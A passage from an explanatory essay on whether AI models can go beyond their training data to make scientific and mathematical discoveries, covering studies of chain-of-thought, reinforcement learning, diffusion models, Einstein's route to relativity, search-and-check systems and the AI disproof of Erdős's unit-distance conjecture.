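Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. All four went from near-perfect scores on the easiest problems to near zero on the hardest. Unfamiliarity was only part of the cause. On the matrix problems, DeepSeek-R1 spent about 65% of its written reasoning on calculation at the easiest level but under 40% at the hardest, where it guessed more. The calculations it did carry out on hard problems were more accurate, however. On the easiest problems across the benchmark, about 38% of the wrong responses had contained the right answer before the model changed it. Both are poor uses of effort that better training might well fix.

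### Is written-out reasoning a mirage?

A model's accuracy could drop on larger puzzles because they are harder or because they are further from its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) separate these two causes in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by using tasks that stay about equally easy. They study chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers.

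The researchers trained small models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate result and the answer. The model was right 100% of the time on combinations from the training data. When the researchers trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth, the complete response was right 0.01% of the time. The score was zero when the training data had never included one of the operations.

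Length mattered in the same way. A model trained on four-letter strings failed on five-letter strings and also on three-letter ones, which are normally easier. It tended to add or drop letters until the string had four.

The written reasoning was a poor guide to the answer. On the missing combination, the steps were always right, but the final answers were almost always wrong. When the researchers reversed the order of two operations, the steps were always wrong, but the answers were always right because these two operations give the same result in either order. When a model is used for discovery, a sensible-looking derivation may therefore have little to do with its conclusion.

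Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data.

B is the largest possible error on a problem, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem guarantees good performance close to the training data. But once Δ reaches ½, the term 2BΔ is at least B, so the inequality puts no limit on the error beyond its maximum. A combination that never occurred in training has Δ = 1. The failures on missing combinations are therefore an experimental finding that does not follow from the theorem.

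One result in the same study supports the opposing view. When the researchers trained a failing model further on data that included the missing combination, accuracy recovered quickly even when that combination made up only about 0.015% of the data. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, though a sceptic could say the new data simply filled a gap in its training. A corpus that covers much of the internet will contain a few problems similar to almost any new one, while a network trained on only two operations has far less to draw on. However, Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two existing language models, of 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same tasks. They caution that their artificial tasks may miss much of the variety of natural language.

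### What reinforcement learning adds

The models that do best at mathematics and programming have had a lot of RL after learning from text, so sceptics need to explain why RL has not taken these models beyond the distribution of that text. They usually answer that RL only makes a model more likely to produce what it could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. They compared base models with versions trained by RL on problems that a program can mark. The RL versions solved more problems with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

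Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read one base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it solved and found at least one sound derivation for 24 out of 25. They conclude that RL had concentrated the model on fewer of the solutions it already had. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, offer a mathematical reason. GRPO is a popular RL algorithm, and like its relatives it rewards correct answers while penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible outcome for any one problem is

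new odds of a right answer = e^(1/β) × old odds.

Suppose the multiplier is 1,000. If the base model's success rate on a problem is 1%, it rises to about 91%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to 0.1%. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

Their experiments fit the formula. A small model trained separately on two operations scored 0% on combinations of them, and RL did not help. When combinations made up 2.5% of the original training data, the model scored 75%, and RL could then add up to 10 percentage points.

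The formula limits models less than it seems to, because language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. A measured score of 0% doesn't show that the probability is zero either. In one of their tests, a model trained only on two- and three-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems, but RL on those problems still raised its accuracy by 6 points.

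The multiplier can also be enormous. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) sets β at 0.05 in its experiments, which makes the multiplier e^20, or about 485 million. The formula would then allow a one-in-a-million success to become almost certain. In practice, the obstacle is finding the first success, because the algorithm learns only from answers the model produces. At the paper's eight tries per round, a one-in-a-million answer would turn up about once in 125,000 rounds. Easier problems that lead up to the hard one could shorten that wait a lot, because practice on one problem can raise the odds on another, an effect the formula leaves out by treating each problem separately.

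Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results fall between the two positions. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. After RL on longer problems, a model that knew only the forward method levelled off at around 60%, and one that knew only the backward method at around 50%. A model that knew both rose above 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. RL also extended the known methods to longer problems, provided it used harder problems than the earlier training had, but it produced no new method.

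Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current" RL methods and suggest longer training and more interaction with an environment. Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), which argues that prolonged RL already expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its base. The dispute is open, but it is now largely about particular training recipes, and a negative result for one recipe is only weak evidence about others.

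The phrase "already in the base model" also means something only with a limit on the number of tries, because random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues admit. Even at 128 tries, someone has to pick out the right answer. If nobody can, a model that is right once in 128 tries is close to useless, so one that is right most of the time is a real gain, whether or not its reasoning is new.

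### New pictures from old patches

Even if the sceptics are right that a model can use only pieces of its training data, it could still make a great many new things. Image generators are an unusually clear example.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to its training pictures until only noise is left. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with the puzzle that a network which learned this reversal perfectly from a finite set of pictures could only reproduce those pictures. At each step, it would estimate which training picture the noisy image had come from and move the image slightly closer to that picture. The same picture would then look more likely at the next step, and this would continue until the image was an exact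 copy.

Real networks of this type make new pictures because their design prevents them from learning the perfect solution. In the convolutional networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied, the change to each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, and the network applies roughly the same rule everywhere in the image. Each small patch therefore drifts towards whichever training patch it most resembles, regardless of how distant patches change. The result is a mosaic of patches from different places in different training pictures.

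Their simplest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. If each pixel depends on a three-by-three neighbourhood, the finished picture has to meet a much looser condition, that every pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick always meet this condition. A picture 32 pixels high has 16 pairs of rows, and colouring each pair black or white independently gives 2^16, or 65,536, pictures from stripes alone. None contains a grey pixel, because neither training picture does.

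The theory also closely predicted the output of trained convolutional networks when given the same starting noise, with a typical r² of about 0.9 or higher on four standard image collections (1 would be a perfect match). It even reproduced the networks' images of trousers with three legs. These appear because, in the last stages of generation, each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg when there are already two elsewhere.

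The match was weaker, at 0.77, for a network that also had attention, a component that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. Its pictures often looked like coherent objects carved out of the predicted mosaic. Language models rely heavily on attention, so this account should not be taken as a theory of how they write. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) calls it "a potential mechanism" even for images. The account does show that a system can use only local pieces of its training data and still produce far more new combinations than it has examples.

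### What a hard limit would require

Task failures could show that models cannot go beyond their training data only if the failures persisted with larger models, more varied data, longer RL, more attempts and the use of tools. Most of the experiments above hold several of these factors fixed, usually at a low level, because controlled experiments would otherwise be too expensive.

Anyone defending the limit must also say in advance what counts as outside the training distribution. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would be a problem for them under almost any definition. If the proof were outside the distribution, then a model would have helped to reach something outside it. If it were inside because the corpus is full of mathematics, then the distribution would include a proof that no one had ever written, and staying within it would not be much of a restriction.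 The narrower claim that a particular model fails on a particular change of task avoids this problem because it can be tested.

Current models are still uneven in ways that distance from the training data does not obviously explain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

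## The view that discovery needs new concepts or new observations

Some critics argue more from what discovery requires than from how models score when a task changes. One argument is that the greatest discoveries need a new premise, which neither finding patterns nor proving theorems can supply. Another is that only observation can settle a claim about nature, so a system with only text can propose a theory but cannot confirm it. Either argument could be right without the other, though people often conflate them.

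### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with the knowledge available to him. Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems.

The argument begins with three kinds of inference described by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose we have a rule (all loaves from the corner bakery are sourdough), a case (this loaf came from the corner bakery) and a result (this loaf is sourdough). Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result, and only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction goes from the rule and a surprising result to the case, as when someone finds a sourdough loaf on the kitchen table and guesses where it came from.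 Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, and this much bigger step is the one that matters for general relativity.

Einstein drew a diagram of discovery in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line jumps from sense experience (E) up to a set of axioms (A). People then deduce particular statements from the axioms and compare them with experience. Einstein insisted that no logical path leads from E to A. Zahavy thinks machines are rapidly mastering deduction from axioms but have no means of making the jump from experience to axioms.

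On this account, induction could not have produced general relativity because there were too few data. Newton's theory gives every body an inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass, which determines how hard gravity pulls on it. The theory assumed that the two are equal, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The only known failure was Mercury, whose orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century more than the theory predicted, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that minimised its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce.

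Deduction could not have produced the jump either, because the equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, was a premise of the theory. Zahavy concedes that a model might well detect the conflict between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time, and that it could plausibly derive the rest if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein two years, because in 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them after wrongly concluding that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

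Einstein said the principle came from the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall as they do on Earth. Zahavy concludes that Einstein made the jump by simulating a bodily experience, and that language models, which have no such experience, are "structurally incapable" of making it. Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, a system such as DeepMind's Genie that generates an environment in which an agent can act. An AI could then cut the cable of a simulated elevator and see what happens.

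### Discovery as compression

Zahavy is arguing against a view that Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, states in its purest form. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defines a discovery as an unusually large improvement in how compactly an observer can describe its data. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that saves a great many bits in recording falling apples, and general relativity saves more, because it also covers deviations that Newton's law leaves unexplained. Let L(T) be the number of bits needed to state a theory T, and D(T) the number needed to record the observations once T is known. A new theory is then worth its cost if

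L(new) − L(old) < D(old) − D(new).

Zahavy objects that when Mercury's orbit is almost the only anomaly to explain, it may be simpler to keep Newton's theory and add a planet. This is a good objection given the evidence available in 1907.

Einstein did use an observed error from the start, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, though it was small and did not show which premise to change. In a letter of December 1907, printed in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he told a friend that he was working on a relativistic analysis of gravitation and hoped it would explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and the engineer Michele Besso tried the calculation with an early version of the theory. Zahavy's own history lists the failure on Mercury among the reasons Einstein gave up that version in 1915.

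The compression view has a different weakness. It ranks theories that already exist but does not explain how anyone comes up with a better one. Schmidhuber acknowledges that there is no general way to find the shortest program for a given set of data. But his proposed agent does more than fit the data it is given, because it is rewarded for compression progress and so has an incentive to seek out experiments that would reveal new regularities.

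### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Suppose Zahavy is right that Einstein found the equivalence principle by abduction, that he did it by imagining a bodily experience, and that a language model cannot do the same. It follows that a model cannot discover the principle the way Einstein did. Concluding that a model cannot discover it at all requires the further claim that there is no other way to do so, which is an empirical claim that a single good example could refute.

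*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a model that handles both images and text and was given a figure from work on gravitational memory, the lasting trace that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the mathematical structure in the figure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer counts such an episode as abduction only if the prompt did not supply the correspondence, the model spelled out what maps onto what, the correspondence led to something independently checkable, and the check came after the guess. Farmer presents the case only as a counterexample to the universal claim that models cannot perform abduction. Zahavy could still reply that the model did not invent a new principle, because it matched two structures that already existed.

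Physics has its own examples of other routes. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant. Classical physics let energy take any value, and it implied that a hot body should radiate an infinite amount. Planck reached his postulate by working on equations, with a counting method borrowed from Ludwig Boltzmann, and without imagining how anything would feel. Balani and Panda probably give the infinity too large a part in the story, since Planck already had a formula that fitted the measurements and was looking for a way to derive it. They also report a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later obtained Einstein's equations largely by deduction, from special relativity and quantum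 theory. Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, though, so his route shows that a path exists and not that anyone could have found it in 1907.

Balani and Panda still think current models lack something. They suggest that a system will abandon a rule only if being wrong carries a physical penalty, whereas a language model uses no more energy for a false answer than for a true one. In an experiment they cite, a model with 70 billion weights got 100% of questions right when it had to retrieve established results and 17% when it had to extrapolate, yet its uncertainty about the next token barely changed. This is good evidence that the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, but much weaker evidence that new ideas require physical penalties for error, a prediction Balani and Panda have not tested. A programmer could also tell a system to reject any theory that predicts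 infinite energy, regardless of how much energy the system itself uses.

Simple enumeration can also produce new premises. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes his search in 2000 for the simplest axiom from which all of Boolean logic follows. The simplest system known at the time used nine operations. His computer listed the possibilities in order and found a single axiom with six, which a theorem prover then confirmed. This was far easier than finding an axiom for an unknown theory, because logic was already a finished one. Still, the fact that a statement is a premise doesn't imply that no mechanical procedure could have written it down.

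Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, object that a model's hypotheses have only an "abductive appearance", picked up from human texts that encode reasoning. They may be right about the process, but a correct new hypothesis is equally useful however it was produced, so their objection does not show a limit on what models can discover. It is, however, a good reason to distrust a hypothesis that merely sounds plausible.

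The claim that models are "structurally incapable" is therefore a prediction, and researchers have begun to test it with models trained only on old text. The limited evidence on abduction suggests a weakness that varies in degree. Balani and Panda cite the InAbHyD benchmark, on which models find good, simple explanations in simple invented worlds but do much worse as the worlds get more complicated.

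### What relativity was made of

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) sets out a closely related objection, that language models recombine what they have read, while special relativity meant abandoning the framework of 1905. The history is less tidy than that. Hendrik Lorentz had already written down the equations relating the measurements of two observers in relative motion, including

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

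where t and x are one observer's time and position, t′ is the other's time, v is their relative speed and c is the speed of light. Henri Poincaré regarded t′ as a fictitious time. Einstein took it to be simply the time that the moving observer's clock shows, and so gave up the idea of a single time for everyone.

General relativity drew on even more. Ernst Mach's work persuaded Einstein that observers moving at constant velocity should have no special status. Maxwell's theory provided the model of a field, and Grossmann introduced Einstein to Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. The final equation of November 1915 is

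R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik.

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of spacetime, in terms that came from Riemann's geometry and its later development. The right side describes matter and energy with a quantity Einstein took from Max von Laue. The equation is an example of recombination if recombination means making a new statement out of existing parts.

Historians disagree about how much credit that leaves for Einstein. According to Princeton University Press' *Jürgen Renn and Hanoch Gutfreund at Oxford Literary Festival*, the two men's book *The Einsteinian Revolution* presents relativity as the outcome of a long evolution of knowledge and rejects the myth of the lone genius. *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene* (2025) criticises Renn's history for elevating Lorentz and obscuring Einstein's originality.

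Both sides can accept that the parts of Einstein's theory already existed and that somebody had to choose among them. Einstein dropped the right assumptions and knew what to replace them with. Anyone can negate an assumption, but if a theory rests on 50 of them, there are 50 ways to drop one and 1,225 ways to drop two, and nearly all of these fail to produce a better theory.

### Asking a better question

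Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks models are bad at discovery because of how developers train and test them. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he recalls having been an excellent student who became a mediocre researcher, good at answering questions but unable to doubt what the books said. Copernicus, by contrast, went against what Wolf calls his entire training dataset. Most benchmarks reward the skills of a good student, because they ask hard questions with known answers. Wolf expects current methods to produce "yes-men on servers" that fill in gaps between things people already know.

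An OpenAI model has disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics, since Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That statement is now out of date. But Wolf wanted a connection that opens up a new area of research, and predicted that models would soon write exceptionally elegant proofs without making one. One of Wolf's own examples of a paradigm shift looks a lot like recombination. Biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial defence system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf blames the incentives in training, so better incentives might fix the problem.

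In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A is a new solution or capability, such as a weather forecast or a transistor. Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws. Category C is a new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity. AI has produced plenty in A and some in B, but as of July 2026 the researchers could not find any examples in C. They also see a drift in the wrong direction, from early programs that extracted explicit formulas from data to the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures, which predict very accurately without offering a theory.

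Yet they do not blame a lack of creativity, citing growing evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit. A large enough search easily produces new ideas, but judging which one will be worth years of work is hard. Good physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus, while Einstein stuck with an unpopular idea for about a decade.

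To get around this, Shalyt and colleagues propose a theorem prover whose axioms can change. An ordinary prover starts from fixed axioms and works towards a conclusion. Theirs would adopt temporary axioms, derive consequences, compare these with data, and revise the axioms whenever a contradiction appeared.

The empty third category suggests a limit on AI, but how strongly is unclear. Very few physicists ever make a discovery of this kind, and capable AI systems have existed for only a few years. Shalyt and colleagues add that the era of simple, testable revolutions in physics may be over, in which case humans would fail too. To test whether AI is incapable of such discoveries or there are none left to make, they suggest using artificial worlds with hidden laws, where a simple theory certainly exists.

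### What only observation can settle

A system that invented excellent premises would still have to find out which were true. A theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 uses quantum gravity as an example. Physicists already have several elaborate candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment to determine which is correct. An AI could add another theory, perhaps a better one, but physicists would still need an experiment to tell whether it was right.

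Evidence moves opinion between two theories according to Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(data | theory 1) / P(data | theory 2).

If two theories predict the existing data equally well, reading the data again gives no reason to prefer either one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. The Earth's diameter would shorten by about 6 centimetres. Einstein's theory explained the same result without an ether.

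Existing data can sometimes still favour one side. In 1916 the geophysicist Emil Wiechert also explained Mercury's orbit while keeping the ether. According to an editors' note in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Wiechert's formula contained a constant, which he set at about 10.7 to match the observed discrepancy of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Einstein's theory gave 43 with no adjustable constant. If, for illustration, Wiechert's constant could equally well have produced any value from 0 to 100 arcseconds, his theory had a 10% chance of giving a value between 40 and 50, while Einstein's was certain to. The data would then favour Einstein's theory by ten to one, which a careful reader could work out without new observations.

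Ten to one does not settle the matter, however, and reasoning can go wrong. *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments* notes that Einstein predicted in 1911 how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and that by 1915 his prediction had doubled. Both figures came from careful theory, and it took observations of a solar eclipse in 1919 to show that the larger one was right.

Explaining a known result is also less impressive when a language model does it. The Science 2.0 physicist would want to know whether the result was in the training data, and how many theories the developers tried before announcing the one that fitted. A numerical prediction published before the measurement avoids both problems.

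This argument barely applies to mathematics, where a valid proof settles a question regardless of what the physical world is like, as recent AI proofs have shown. Zahavy also limits his embodiment proposal to the physical sciences. The argument applies more to physics, although a few compact laws rule out most wrong ideas before anyone builds an experiment. It applies even more to biology, which has fewer such laws and whose processes interact at many scales at once. For example, each link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome seemed sound in theory, but trials still haven't settled whether the treatment works.

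The limit applies only to text, and an AI can also use instruments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test of this in five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert could run experiments in them for up to 24 hours. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert discovered all five laws of the chemistry world. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, it found no more than three of the five with either GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. The simulated instruments also always worked, whereas somebody has to build, calibrate and repair real ones.

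## The view that search and checking carry models past their data

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began asking why language models, which had memorised much of what people have written down, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would notice when two findings pointed to the same cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) describes an early reply, that models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By 2025 that seemed less clear, and Patel had still not heard a good answer.

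The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), suggested that nobody was running the search. People keep thinking in the background while they do other things, and sometimes have an idea unrelated to the task at hand. A model runs only when somebody prompts it, and its weights don't change afterwards, so whatever it worked out is lost. Gwern proposed a loop that picks two items from memory at random, has a model look for a non-obvious link between them, has a model acting as critic score the result, and stores the few good ones. The loop can then pair each stored idea with anything already in memory.

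Nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, so the loop is expensive. Gwern guesses that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight. But AI companies might, because they could train their next, cheaper models on the stored ideas.

The critic is the weak point, because a long search tends to find bad ideas that a fallible critic will accept. Gwern raises this problem and leaves open whether something outside the loop has to review the results. A response posted under the same title, *LLM Daydreaming*, argues that models had already produced some insights but lacked reliability. If that is right, a dependable way to reject bad ideas would help a lot, even if the ideas got no better.

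### Proposing, checking and keeping

On the fourth view, models go beyond their training data through a loop of search and checking. A model proposes candidates, such as proofs or programs, and a checker tests them. The software keeps the candidates that pass or score best, and the model varies them in the next round. Developers can also train the model on the candidates the software keeps, so that it makes better proposals.

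Repetition helps even without the later steps. If each proposal is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n proposals is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each proposal has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, a batch of 50,000 will contain at least one correct proposal more than 99% of the time. Without a checker, nobody could tell the five or so correct proposals from the rest.

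Keeping and varying candidates can help far more. Suppose a better program needs ten separate improvements, and the model finds any particular one in 1% of its attempts. It would find all ten at once about once in 10^20 attempts. If the checker gives a higher score for each improvement, the software can keep the first and look for the next, and finding all ten takes 1,000 attempts or fewer on average. This doesn't work if the checker only accepts or rejects finished answers, because the software can't tell which partial improvements to keep.

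Google DeepMind built several early examples. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Its network suggested moves, a search explored where they led, and training pushed the network towards the moves the search had favoured. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short programs. A computer ran and scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt as examples. One task was to find as many points as possible on an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found 512, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve (2025), which rewrites longer programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer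 than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

In all three cases, a computer could score the candidates quickly and almost unambiguously. Open problems in pure mathematics are harder to search because there is often nothing to measure until the proof is complete.

### A low success rate on many problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. AI companies realised they could use the list as a test, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts.

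*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports the first large-scale trial on open problems of formal proof search, in which a language model writes proofs in Lean and Lean accepts or rejects them. The best system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler system, which alternated between the model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

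That is a success rate of 2.5% on the Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempt, each solution would have cost about $12,000, including failures. This is cheap for a theorem, and it supports Gwern's point that someone has to be willing to pay for the failed attempts.

Two months earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had told Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that systematic studies found AI tools succeeded on any given problem 1% or 2% of the time, while only the successes appeared on social media. AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems by then, almost all of which had hardly been studied before. The solutions typically combined an obscure technique with a result from another paper. Tao also complained that the tools either solved a problem or failed, and seldom left partial progress to build on.

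Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*. That Christmas, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted an AI proof of Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. They did solve Problem 728 in January. Showing that a model has gone beyond its data therefore requires checking that its result is both correct and new, and checking for novelty still depends on people who know the literature.

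### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026 a model solved a problem that specialists had worked on for decades. Take n points in the plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it from doing so. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

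Nine mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof extends Erdős's own idea. Each point can be written as a complex number a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has length 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. The more numbers of length 1 share a denominator, the more unit-distance neighbours each point on a fine grid has.

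The model replaced the numbers a + bi with elements of larger number systems, called number fields, and let the size of the field grow without limit. The points form a regular lattice in a high-dimensional space, which the construction then projects onto the plane. If f is half the degree of the field (a measure of its size), the rewritten proof gives at most B^f points and at least ½A^f unit-distance pairs, where A and B are fixed and A is larger than B. The number of pairs is therefore at least

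½ n^(log A / log B),

and the exponent stays above 1 however large f becomes. The margin can be tiny. A simple version in the mathematicians' paper has δ at about 6 × 10^−38, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 0.014, but any fixed number above zero refutes the conjecture.

Most of the proof's parts were old. The argument requires an endless supply of fields that stay well behaved as they grow, and number theorists have known how to build them since the work of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s. Researchers in coding theory and sphere packing had already used such fields. The step that produces numbers of length 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used for a different purpose, although they needed only one such number and this proof requires many. The new parts were letting the field grow in this problem and the two lemmas that turn a growing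 field into points in the plane. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan remarked that the proof introduced small new abstractions while drawing on existing ideas, which fits this account.

The abridged reasoning that OpenAI released shows how the model reached the idea. It wrote that the best arrangements might come from number fields of enormous degree and that these might be a source of counterexamples, and it concluded that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Its argument was more complicated than necessary, because it used many prime numbers where Sawin later saw that one was enough.

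Mathematicians disagree about how creative this was. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted by OpenAI, thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, by Aschieri, reports that Bloom was less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample and, with hindsight, a natural though difficult generalisation of Erdős's grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* likewise describes the result as a clever use of existing ideas, not a radical break with earlier progress.

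The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* credits the model with working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and putting in the considerable effort needed to apply known methods until one succeeded. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few had much reason to spend months trying to disprove it. Models can be held back in a similar way. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

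The case fits the fourth view less neatly than FunSearch does. The model produced its proof in one go, without a checker sending back failed attempts, so any search took place within its written reasoning. People checked the proof afterwards, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) later verified the argument in 14,831 lines of Lean, taking two older theorems as given. OpenAI had also searched across problems by trying the model on a collection of them. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that this sort of search might explain the success, and points out that a mathematician later got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. However, anyone reproducing it already knew that a counterexample existed. The objection is fair against the claim that the new model was a leap in intelligence, but it doesn't count against the view that searching and checking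 can produce new theorems.

Bloom and three other mathematicians soon built on the result, using related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, Patel accepted that the unit-distance result was the kind of discovery his question had asked for. He admitted to moving the goalposts when he named the next tests, posing interesting problems and inventing concepts that unify fields.

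### Fluids, algorithms and the question of credit

In that conversation, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes three ways an AI might solve a great problem. It might link two existing fields, build a new theory, or work through a very long argument without any new theory. The unit-distance proof is clearly of the first kind.

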